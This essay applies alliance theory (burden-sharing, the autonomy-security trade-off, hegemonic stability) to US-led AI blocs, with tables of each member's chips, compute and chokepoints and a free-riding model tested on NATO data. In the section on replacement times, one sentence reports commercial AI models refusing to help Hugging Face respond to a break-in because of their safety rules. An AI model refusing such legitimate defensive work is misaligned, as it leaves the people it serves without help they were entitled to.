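# Asymmetric Alliances and Control by the Strongest Member: Judging Whether an Allied AI Bloc Will Follow Its Largest Contributor

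## What it means for an alliance to drift toward its strongest member

An alliance is an agreement among states to act together for a shared purpose, most often defence. It is asymmetric when one member is far stronger than the others, as the United States is in NATO and in its security treaty with Japan. Economists have studied who pays for such alliances since the 1960s, and political scientists have studied who gives way to whom. Governments have recently begun to form AI partnerships in which the United States is again the strongest member. The earlier research can help us judge whose preferences a group of allies will come to serve if it holds a lead in AI together.

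*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a plan in which a coalition of democracies builds artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) before anyone else and uses the advantage to protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies would be uniquely placed to do this, though China may be able to compete. If several governments hold the advantage jointly, each can check the others, but if the leader makes the coalition's decisions, the coalition is closer to a national project with foreign contributors. Katzke and Futerman worry that a national project would concentrate power inside the state that runs it. The same worry applies to an alliance, where power could concentrate in the leading member.

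An allied AI bloc is a group of states that pool or coordinate AI models, computing, chips, money or rules, whether by treaty or informally. Its leader is the largest contributor, which in present cases is the United States, and every other state is a junior member. The bloc drifts when its policies, terms of access or rules move over time toward what the leader would choose alone.

### Three kinds of bloc

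The loosest kind is a supply-chain partnership, such as Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF. Members coordinate policy on the minerals, chips and factories that AI depends on, but each keeps its own. Junior members can matter a great deal because some control a chokepoint, an input that others cannot soon replace. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and above all to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips.

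In a shared-access bloc, companies in the leading country train and run the models, and the other members use them on agreed terms. Those members may contribute money, energy, data-centre sites or political support, but the models stay on servers that the leading country's companies control.

A joint development project would go furthest. Belfield proposes one in which the United States, its allies and the large AI companies would together pay for computing clusters that may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, whose partner countries fall into tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

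### What the members share and what they could do without

A public good is a benefit that providers cannot withhold from any member and that one member's use does not reduce. Military deterrence is the standard example. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Olson and Zeckhauser remark that once NATO was defending Germany and France, defending Belgium too cost almost nothing. (They define public goods a little more loosely, requiring only one of the two properties.) Members can therefore free-ride, which means enjoying the shared benefit while others pay for it.

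An excludable good is a benefit the provider can withhold from chosen members. Access to a model that runs on a company's servers is excludable, since the company can close an account, and so is a shipment of chips. An AI bloc would produce both excludable and non-excludable goods. If its lead deters a common adversary, every member is safer whether or not it contributed, and published safety research is open to all. But a junior member would join mostly for the models and chips, which can be withheld.

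A member's outside option is what it would get if it acted without the bloc. Belfield sketches one for America's allies, a project of their own that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks it might give the allies some leverage, but calls it very much a second-best alternative, partly because the East Asian members rely on the United States for defence against China.

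As an illustration, an invented bloc has four members, A, B, C and D, with 60, 20, 12 and 8 percent of its resources. A has the largest share, so it is the leader, and the other three are junior members.

### Paying, voting and getting one's way

The member that pays the most, the member with the most votes and the member that gets its way can be different members, though people often treat them as one. If each member of the example bloc has one vote, A can lose three to one while paying 60 percent of the bill. If votes are proportional to resources and a simple majority decides, A wins every vote by itself and B's 20 percent never changes the result. Voting power, meaning how often a member's vote decides the result, can thus be very different from a member's share of the votes.

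Money can also buy informal control, meaning influence exercised outside the formal voting rules. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed in 1966 that many smaller states were failing to pay their quotas at the United Nations, which raised the American share enough to threaten the organisation's independence. Junior members can have informal control too. Belfield expects that they would have no decision-making rights in a joint AI project, but argues that the United States would still have to keep most of them more or less on board because they could leave.

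Paying more does not reliably bring a junior member more freedom. Japan's military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and Japan has taken on a wider range of joint missions. Yet Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* shows that the area of American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s.

A leader that complains about paying most of an alliance's costs may still partly prefer that arrangement. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, the United States has sometimes wanted its allies not to maximise their military capabilities, even when stronger allies would have saved it money. The article explains this with what it calls alliance control theory, in which a patron decides how hard to press an ally for contributions based on the ally's latent military potential, the outside threat and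 the patron's own resources. If that is right, a large American share of an AI bloc's costs would be weak evidence that the other members were taking advantage of the United States, because it might be paying to keep them dependent.

### How to recognise drift

Policy outcomes are the most direct sign of drift. Suppose the example bloc must set a common level of export control on AI chips, from 0 (no control) to 100 (a complete ban). A wants 80, B wants 50, C wants 40 and D wants 30. The plain average is 50, and the average weighted by each member's resources is about 65. If the bloc starts at 50 and settles at 65, it has moved roughly as far as it would if members had influence in proportion to their resources. If it reaches 75, it has moved well beyond that.

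Terms of access are a second sign, and probably the one to watch most closely where the leader hosts the models. They cover which members get which systems, how soon, at what price and on what conditions, and who can cut a member off. Suppose B, C and D at first receive each new model on the same day as A's own agencies. If a few years later they receive it three months after A's agencies do, and only if they have adopted A's export rules, the bloc has drifted even if its official policy has not changed.

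Changes to the rules are slower and easier to overlook. They include new voting thresholds, new conditions of membership, and the transfer of decisions from a council to an office that A staffs. Such a change may have no visible effect when members agree to it, but it shifts who will win the next dispute, so it is useful as an early warning.

Two other situations can be mistaken for drift. In one, the leader was dominant from the start. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and weighted voting as ways to govern his joint project, but concludes that the US government would most likely be the primary decision-maker and would notify or consult the others. Such a project would have little room to drift, and its junior members could protect themselves only in the founding negotiation. In the other, the members' own preferences converge, perhaps because they all come to fear the same adversary.

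We can tell these apart by looking at concessions. A concession is how far a junior member's policy moves from that member's own preference toward the leader's. The table shows member B in the example bloc, where A wants 80 throughout and B applies whatever level the bloc sets.

| Case | Bloc policy, year 1 | Bloc policy, year 5 | B's own preference, year 1 | B's own preference, year 5 | B's concession in year 5 |
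|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Dominance from the start | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Convergence | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 0 |

The bloc's policy follows the same path under drift and convergence, so an observer who watches policy alone cannot distinguish them. The observer also needs evidence of what B would want by itself, such as what B did before it joined or what similar states outside the bloc are doing. Such evidence will usually be poor. The third paper in *Essays Relating to the Dynamics of Power and Policy Differences between States*, a dissertation partly about asymmetric alliances, finds that as tension between the great powers rises, weaker states in multilateral alliances align more closely with their protector, while weaker states in bilateral alliances do not. The closer alignment could be convergence, since members who face the same danger may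 come to want the same things, but it could equally be drift, since a frightened member needs its protector more and is less able to refuse it.

### Who exploits whom

Three bodies of theory bear on what would happen to the example bloc, and at first sight they disagree.

Olson and Zeckhauser treat an alliance as providing a public good. Each member buys more of it only as long as the next unit is worth its cost to that member alone. A has the most at stake, so it goes on buying after the others have stopped, and its purchases already cover most of what B, C and D want. In the extreme case A supplies everything. Shimizu (2015), in *Economics of Alliances*, calls this the exploitation hypothesis, meaning that the small members exploit the large one. Olson and Zeckhauser also think the small members have the stronger bargaining position. A would hurt itself most by carrying out a threat to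 stop contributing, and it has little to gain, because even a generous contribution from D would be small. Looking back on the article, Zeckhauser accepts that the biggest member could press its partners to spend more, but expects this to work better where the sums are small. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) presents evidence against the theory and argues that, more than twenty years on, the meaning of the free-rider claim about America's allies was still very much in doubt.

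In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow offered a different account, the autonomy-security trade-off, in which a state gains protection from an ally and gives up some freedom to set its own policy. As Miyaoka reports, Morrow defines autonomy as the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo. In return for protection, the strong state may receive military bases or a degree of control over its ally's foreign and domestic policies. *Asymmetric Alliance Treaties* (Turney 2017) describes a similar exchange, in which the major power extends the reach of its foreign policy and the minor power gains security guarantees. On this view B, C and D do give something in return for protection, because they give up some control over their own policy. Morrow also predicts that an ally whose military capabilities are growing will demand more autonomy from its partner. If the same holds for AI,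 the alliance should drift toward a leader that pulls further ahead, because that leader will ask for more autonomy as its lead grows.

Hegemonic stability theory concerns a hegemon, a state strong enough to supply or impose the rules of an international order. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates two strands that other writers had conflated. A benevolent hegemon supplies the order and bears much of the cost, so the small members do about as well as they do in Olson and Zeckhauser's account. A coercive hegemon sets the rules and makes the others contribute. What the theory predicts for the example bloc therefore depends on whether A is benevolent or coercive. Snidal doubts that the members need a hegemon. Both strands assume that the smaller states cannot act collectively, and his models show that a hegemon's decline may leave the whole group better off.

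Part of the disagreement disappears once cost and policy are considered separately. Olson and Zeckhauser mainly explain who bears the cost, and Morrow explains who gives up freedom of action, so A can do badly on the first and well on the second. Olson and Zeckhauser observe in a footnote that a member may carry part of its burden by making policy concessions instead of supplying forces. The members that get the policy they wanted then value the alliance more and contribute still more, while the members that gave way value it less and contribute still less. If A gets its export controls raised from 50 to 75, for example, the bloc becomes worth more to A and less to B, so A's share of the cost grows and B's shrinks. A short further inference, which Olson and Zeckhauser do not draw, is that B will have less to bargain with in the next dispute, and that payment and control will reinforce each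 other.

Whether the leader can credibly threaten its allies remains in dispute. Olson and Zeckhauser think that it mostly cannot, because signing a treaty deprives a large power of its strongest threat, which is to leave a small ally undefended, and because an ally that falls to the enemy makes the enemy stronger. Their reasoning holds best for a public good. But if A can suspend B's access to a model this afternoon and restore it next week, A loses much less by carrying out the threat, and B has more reason to believe it. A would still run some risk, since B might turn to a rival's models or retaliate by withholding something A needs. The size of that risk depends on what B, C and D supply and how soon A could replace it.

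## Measuring who contributes what and who needs whom

To judge what A would risk by cutting B off, we need to know what each member contributes and how badly the others need it. A contribution table lists what each member provides, with one row per member and one column per input: frontier models, installed computing, capital spending, chip design and fabrication, lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon), minerals, energy, talent and markets. To measure how badly the others need each input, we also need to know how long they would take to replace it.

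### Filling in the table

No single source covers every column. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counts models from the research organisation Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives a figure for the EU. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers some of the smaller holders. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is the fullest source on chips, minerals and energy, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is the fullest on spending. The think tanks Chatham House and Carnegie Endowment add details on lithography and the Gulf. A dash marks a cell with no comparable figure.

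| Member | Notable models, 2025 | AI computing | Capital spending | Chip design and fabrication | Most advanced lithography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 72% of world supply since 2022 | Over $700bn expected from five companies in 2026 | Nvidia chips provide over 60% of world AI computing; Micron makes 15% of high-bandwidth memory | None |
| Japan | — | Marginal | — | Chip materials and production tools | None |
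| South Korea | 5 | — | — | About 85% of high-bandwidth memory; Samsung's chip plants | None |
| Taiwan | — | — | — | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | None |
| Netherlands | — | In the EU figure | In the EU figure | — | ASML is the only supplier |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Marginal | — | — | None |
| EU | 1 (France) | Under 5% | Up to €10bn of public money for large AI data centres, meant to attract €20bn more | Chips for cars and industry | Counted under the Netherlands |
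| Gulf states | — | Largely planned | Capital on offer to developers | — | None |
| Source | Stanford HAI | Epoch AI, MUFG, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Brookings, Carnegie Endowment | Rhodium Group, Stanford HAI, Brookings | Chatham House |

(High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that AI chips need alongside their processors.) The other four columns are harder to put into numbers.

| Member | Minerals | Energy | Talent | Markets |
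|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A small germanium industry, shared with Canada and Belgium | Short of grid capacity through 2030 | Most AI researchers of any country | 5,427 data centres |
| Japan | — | Makes grid equipment and generators | Robotics and precision engineering | Large manufacturers |
| South Korea | — | Makes grid equipment and generators | Most AI patents per person | Electronics, cars, ships |
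| Taiwan | — | — | — | Sells heavily to the United States |
| Netherlands | — | — | — | In the EU market |
| United Kingdom | — | — | DeepMind, which Google owns | — |
| EU | Belgian germanium | — | Research institutions | A continental market with its own rules |
| Gulf states | — | Power for data centres | — | — |
| Source | Rhodium Group | Rhodium Group, Carnegie Endowment | Stanford HAI, Brookings, Chatham House | Stanford HAI, Brookings |

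The model counts are a rough measure because Epoch keeps adding old models to its list and counts a model for every country where one of its authors works. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, has since put the 2025 totals at 59 for the United States and eight for South Korea. The counts also cover notable models, which need not be frontier models. According to Rhodium Group, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the junior members' counts would all be zero if only those models were included.

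The American lead in money is about as large. If the EU attracts all the private investment it hopes for, its data-centre programme will total about $35 billion, or 5 percent of what the five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. The lead in computing also seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly estimates, puts the American share of new computing at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

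The minerals column is nearly empty because the main supplier is outside the bloc. Rhodium Group reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials and controls about 79 percent of the production of germanium, which fibre-optic cable depends on. The United States and its allies are therefore mostly in the same position on minerals, and few of them have any to withhold from one another. China is also ahead on energy. Rhodium expects it to have enough electricity by 2030 for data centres equivalent to 280 gigawatts with American hardware, more than double the American projection. Less efficient Chinese chips would cut the useful amount to about 110 gigawatts.

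### Counting errors

Much of what the first row lists belongs to American companies, not the American government. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI computing, Epoch AI estimates. The government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, while private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The government has some control over what the companies sell. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. But being able to stop sales falls far short of being able to commit the companies' chips to a joint project.

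A chip's owner, location and user can all differ, so each needs a separate entry. Customers can rent many large systems remotely, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier laboratories. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor estimate of its share of frontier capacity. Ownership and location also differ for DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million. Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss.

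Another common mistake is to count announced data centres as built ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), a ranking by a data-centre company, credits the United States with computing equal to 39.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Stanford HAI puts the installed total for the whole world at 17.1 million. The ranking must include planned sites, because it draws on an Epoch AI dataset that lists them, although the dataset gives each cluster's status, so they could have been left out. The error is largest for the Gulf. Mr Branding's *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), a blog post based on the ranking, credits the United Arab Emirates with over 23 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI's total for the world. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, later credited ten countries with 79 million.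 The Federal Reserve (2026) avoids the problem by charting existing and planned clusters separately, and a contribution table should do the same. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which should stay out of the installed column until they are running.

The EU row also needs care, because member states don't always act together. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 only after initial opposition from France, and Brookings describes member states competing over who will host the computing, whose national champion will lead and who will pay. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity. But the EU does act as one market, and its rules have changed how large American technology companies behave. It seems best to credit the EU with the market and the regulation, credit each member state with what it controls, and count ASML only once.

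### Why a share of spending is not a share of leverage

The Netherlands has no separate spending entry, yet nobody can make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) advises policymakers to stop measuring influence by economic scale or military spending, because a country's leverage in the supply chain can far exceed its diplomatic weight. That leverage comes from chokepoints, so the table should also show how long it would take to replace each input.

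Most of the evidence on replacement times comes from China, which has spent years trying to make what export controls stop it from buying. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a market commentary that relays other people's estimates, reports that a Chinese lithography machine announced in 2023, of an older type than ASML's best, has never gone into use. It also cites an estimate that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, has a 26 percent yield of working chips on its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. China has made more progress in memory. It depended entirely on foreign memory in 2015, and Rhodium Group now estimates that its main producer is two to three years behind in conventional memory, though still unproven in high-bandwidth memory. An American effort could buy tools and hire engineers from allies, so these cases probably overstate how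 long the United States would need.

| Input | Main holder | Time to replace | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | Months, for a weaker substitute | Within days |
| AI chip fabrication | Taiwan | Years; Samsung and TSMC's American plants could cover part | At once for new chips; installed chips keep running |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Years; Micron could cover part | When chipmakers' stocks run out |
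| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | Unknown; no rival has done it | Slowly, as chipmakers lose new machines and then spare parts |
| Rare earths | China, outside the bloc | About eight years for a new mine | When stocks run out |
| Sites with spare power | Gulf states, among others | Years, but many countries have some | Only at the data centres there |

The entry for models rests partly on a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Rhodium Group, Hugging Face detected the break-in and asked commercial models for help, but their safety rules made them refuse, and it then ran an open-weight Chinese model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines. Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. A junior member that loses access to American models can therefore get a usable replacement quickly if it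 has the chips to run it.

A rough measure of dependence is the damage from losing an input, which equals the loss per month multiplied by the number of months between the end of the buyer's stocks and the arrival of a substitute. Suppose D, with 8 percent of the example bloc's resources, makes a machine part that A needs. A has spares for 12 months and would take 96 months to build its own, so it would lose 5 units of output a month for 84 months, or 420 in all. D uses A's models and would need 6 months to arrange a substitute, losing 10 units a month until then, or 60 in all.

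On these numbers A depends on D seven times as much as D depends on A. But after six months D has lost its 60 units and A has lost nothing, and A's loss does not match D's until the end of the second year. D also loses slightly more relative to its size. A has 60 percent of resources, so its loss of 420 units is 7 per percentage point, while D's loss of 60 units is 7.5. So a small member with a formidable chokepoint may still suffer more, and it suffers first. D would also lose whatever A was paying for the part.

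Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through whole economies using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The same method could compare the members of a bloc.

### American models against Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips

The United States needs Taiwan for nearly all its new AI chips. Installed chips would keep working if supply stopped, but world AI computing has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that pace would otherwise have continued, a year without new chips would leave the world with about 30 percent of the computing it expected to have. American companies own most of the existing stock, but at this rate control of new supply matters more each year. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes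 an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives found that there were generally no good short-term options if China's attempt to unify with Taiwan disrupted the supply. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025 and should reduce this dependence, though most production is still in Taiwan.

Taiwan needs the United States at least as much. American firms design the chips that TSMC makes. In late 2025, the United States imported more from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades (Tom's Hardware, *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China*). If Taiwan withheld chips, it would punish the country that is both its best customer and its protector. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). Losses on that scale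 give the United States a strong reason to defend the island, but they give Taiwan very little to threaten with, because they would come from a war that Taiwan does not want and would fall on everyone, even though people sometimes cite such figures as a measure of Taiwan's leverage.

The United States depends on the Netherlands indirectly, through chipmakers such as TSMC that buy ASML's machines. If ASML stopped supplying them, they could keep using the machines they have, but they could not expand as planned, and without servicing and spare parts the machines would eventually degrade. The harm would take months or years to build up, but no other company could replace ASML.

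The Netherlands in turn depends on the United States for AI services and for permission to sell some chipmaking equipment. Chatham House describes EU member states as overwhelmingly dependent on large American companies for cloud services and frontier models, and the order of June 2026 showed how quickly access can end. American export rules also apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further and force the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing certain machines in China. According to Heffernan, ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the bill could cost it a good deal. Washington thus has a large say in who may buy ASML's machines. A column for which country can legally block a shipment would be worth adding, since it may not be the one with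 the factory.

The United States seems to have the advantage in any dispute that lasts weeks or months. It can suspend models in days, while its allies' chokepoints either work slowly (lithography) or would badly hurt the ally that used them (chips). Over several years the dependence is much more even, because the United States could not easily rebuild either industry. The autonomy-security model is a better guide than a supply table to how much a junior member would concede in the short run.

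### How the table ages

The value of each entry depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins, and Tawil 2026) identifies two variables, how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, access to American models becomes far more valuable, and Washington has more reason to ration it. Positions in the chip supply chain also become more valuable, because the leader needs them to stay ahead. If the gap is small, an ally that loses access can use an open-weight model without giving up much, and the American advantage in models could shrink even while American companies still build the best ones.

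The advantage in computing looks more durable, and it may lead to advantages in other columns. Rhodium Group reports that DeepSeek's founder attributes China's talent gap to its computing gap, since researchers go where they can run experiments. That should favour the United States, although Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) finds that 89 percent fewer AI scholars are moving there than in 2017. Frontier laboratories have also begun using their models to speed up development of the next ones. If this continues, computing may matter more and human researchers less, which would be bad for a member like the United Kingdom that contributes mainly people.

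South Korea might gain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The newer measure, of agent capacity, accounts for memory and communication between chips, so a table kept in H100-equivalents could increasingly understate what Korean memory contributes. The Gulf could gain or lose. American power shortages make its energy more attractive, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

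Chokepoints also weaken when countries use them. Liu recounts that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Something similar may be happening with chipmaking tools in China. Foreign firms still have about three quarters of that market, but according to Rhodium Group, the five largest have lost about 3 percent of their sales there a year since mid-2024, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 percent a year. AI might speed this up by helping engineers design substitutes for Dutch machines or Taiwanese processes. It would probably help less with minerals, where much of the eight years goes into opening a mine.

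The columns therefore go out of date at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity doubles about every nine months, so a computing figure from early 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026. ASML's position has changed much less over the same period, and a yearly check is probably enough for lithography and minerals.

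## Working out who pays and who free-rides

We can't tell how much each member will spend on the bloc just from knowing what it has. Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation of why the largest member usually pays the most began as an assignment at RAND in the summer of 1965. Zeckhauser recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* (2015) that they were asked to find an argument that would persuade America's allies to spend more on the common defence. They concluded instead that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect, which disappointed their superiors.

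### How each member decides what to pay

The model assumes that every government looks after its own interests, that a unit of defence costs every member the same, and that each member takes the others' spending as given. A government's reaction curve plots how much defence it would buy for each amount its allies might supply. Protection from allies works like extra income, and the government will spend some of it on other things, so it buys less defence as its allies buy more.

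The equilibrium is the point where two members' reaction curves cross, because neither then has a reason to change what it spends. But if one member wants much more defence than the other, the curves may never cross, in which case that member supplies all of it.

For the example bloc, we use illustrative numbers and a textbook formula, not an estimate of how real governments behave. Let Q be the total amount of a public good, such as research that makes AI accidents less likely, and let x be the resources a member has left for everything else. Each member's utility (its overall satisfaction) is x^0.8 Q^0.2, and producing one unit of Q takes one unit of resources.

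With this formula, the next unit of Q is worth x/(4Q) to a member. The member stops buying when that value has fallen to 1, the cost of a unit, which happens when x = 4Q. If the member has resources w and the others supply S, it therefore pays

q = 0.2w − 0.8S

or nothing, if the result is negative. That equation is the member's reaction curve. A member on its own spends a fifth of its resources on Q, and it cuts its spending by 0.8 for every unit that the others supply.

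| Member | Resources | Would buy alone | Stops paying once the others supply | Pays in the bloc | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| C | 12 | 2.4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.17 |

A pays 12, far more than the amounts at which B, C and D stop paying, so they pay nothing and no member wants to change what it pays.

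This total is too small by the members' own standards. One more unit would cost 1 and be worth about 1.83 to the four members together, but nobody buys it because A counts only its own benefit and the others are already content. The efficient total is 20, where the next unit would be worth exactly its cost to all four together. The burden is also lopsided, because A pays the whole cost but would get only about 55 percent of the benefit from an extra unit.

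Now suppose resources are 35, 30, 20 and 15. A pays 6.1, B pays 1.1, C and D still pay nothing, and the total falls to 7.2, although the efficient total is still 20. With this formula, a junior member pays nothing unless it has more than four-fifths of the leader's resources, so B is now just large enough to pay, but C is not. If all four had 25, the total would fall further, to 5.9. Greater equality spreads the cost more evenly, but no member then gains enough to buy much by itself.

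Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception to disproportionate burden-sharing. A country that is in an all-out war or feels extremely insecure may not cut its own spending at all as its allies spend more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. If the members of an AI bloc feared a rival that much, their contributions might even out for a time, though the total would still be too small.

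### How the leader's choice becomes the bloc's choice

When one member's demand is much larger than the others', the bloc gets the amount that member would have bought alone. Olson and Zeckhauser present this as a result about quantity, but it also shows that this member controls how much the bloc gets. The example bloc has 12 units because A wants 12, and the members never voted on it.

We can see how one-sided this is by changing what the members want. If A loses interest and the exponent on Q in its formula falls from 0.2 to 0.1, A buys only 6 units and the bloc's total halves from 12 to 6. B, C and D still pay nothing, since even B starts paying only when the others supply less than 5. If instead A's exponent stays at 0.2 and B's doubles to 0.4, B pays 1.5 and A cuts its own spending to 10.8. The total then rises to 12.3, a change of only 0.3 units compared with 6 when A lost interest.

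Zeckhauser draws a comparison with OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, whose members produce their public good, a high oil price, by limiting output. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts. When it later decided to raise output sharply, the price plummeted and OPEC, in his words, "effectively fell apart". If an AI bloc tried to reduce accidents by slowing development, its leader would probably also have to give up the most, and the slowdown would probably last only as long as the leader wanted it to.

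This kind of control need not hurt the junior members. B gets 12 units for free, whereas alone it would have paid for 4. It has cause to complain only if it wants a different kind of good from the one A prefers to buy, as when NATO members disagreed about the mix of nuclear and conventional defence. One practical test is to estimate what the leader would spend if it had no allies. If that amount is close to the bloc's whole budget, the leader is setting the budget, whatever the voting rules are.

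### What NATO's budgets showed in 1964

To test the model, Olson and Zeckhauser compared each NATO member's gross national product (GNP) with the share of GNP it spent on defence. If the small members were free-riding on the large ones, the larger economies should have spent larger shares.

| Country | GNP, 1964 ($bn) | Defence, % of GNP | Rank by GNP | Rank by defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
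| United States | 569.03 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 88.87 | 5.5 | 2 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 79.46 | 7.0 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 73.40 | 6.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Italy | 43.63 | 4.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Canada | 38.14 | 4.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 15.00 | 4.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Belgium | 13.43 | 3.7 | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 7.73 | 3.3 | 9 | 13 |
| Turkey | 6.69 | 5.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Norway | 5.64 | 3.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Greece | 4.31 | 4.2 | 12 | 9 |
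| Portugal | 2.88 | 7.7 | 13 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.53 | 1.7 | 14 | 14 |

The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.490, which is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Different data for 1960 gave 0.635. The relationship also held after adjusting for income per person, so it does not simply reflect richer countries spending more.

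Portugal is the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, 7.7 percent, because it was fighting to keep its colonies. Only Portugal wanted to suppress the independence movement in Angola, so it could not leave the job to its allies. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73.

The United States affects the correlation just as much in the other direction. Without it, the correlation among the other thirteen countries would be about 0.36, too weak to rule out chance. The 1964 figures therefore support the claim that the United States paid a disproportionate share better than the claim that size determined spending among the other countries.

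The small members did not stop paying altogether. The United States had 60 percent of the fourteen members' combined GNP, the same share as A, but did about 71 percent of the defence spending, leaving about 29 percent to the others. They kept paying partly because a small country can buy a fair amount of conventional defence with the first few percent of its national income, and partly because most armies, like Portugal's, also serve their own country's purposes.

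Tests outside NATO gave mixed results. Among 97 members of the United Nations, the larger economies came closer to paying their full quotas in 1961 (a correlation of 0.404). Larger donors also gave more of their income in foreign aid in 1960 (a correlation of 0.770), but in another set of figures, for 1962, the correlation was 0.439 and not significant.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from NATO's shared depots and pipelines. Each member had agreed to pay a fixed percentage of the costs, so a member that wanted another pipeline paid only part of its cost. The model predicts no exploitation of the large by the small under that arrangement, and none occurred. In 1960 the United States paid about 37 percent of these costs, compared with about 74 percent of the members' total military budgets. Larger countries devoted smaller shares of their income to the shared facilities (a correlation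 of −0.538). Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that this was partly because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, which were mostly the smaller members.

Percentage shares would help the example bloc too, but the junior members might not agree to them. If A, B, C and D paid 60, 20, 12 and 8 percent of every unit, all four would want the efficient total of 20. A would still pay 12, but would get 20 units instead of 12. B would pay 4, C 2.4 and D 1.6, and all three would be worse off than they are now, when they get 12 units and pay nothing. Together they would willingly pay at most about 4.8. A would then have to pay the other 15.2, and would still gain.

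### Why the correlation disappeared

Olson and Zeckhauser published their test just as the pattern was ending. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) reviews later studies, which found that larger economies spent a significantly larger share of GDP on defence from 1950 to 1966. After the late 1960s, the relationship was statistically significant only in 1973, during the Vietnam War.

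The economist Todd Sandler and his colleagues explain the change with the joint-product model, in which the same defence spending yields several benefits at once. Nuclear deterrence is a public good for the whole alliance. Conventional forces are only partly public, because troops sent to guard one stretch of border leave others less protected. Some benefits go to one member alone, as when Britain sent forces to the Falklands. In this model, as the share of benefits that are excludable rises, each member has to buy more of its own protection, so free-riding declines and payments come closer to matching what members receive.

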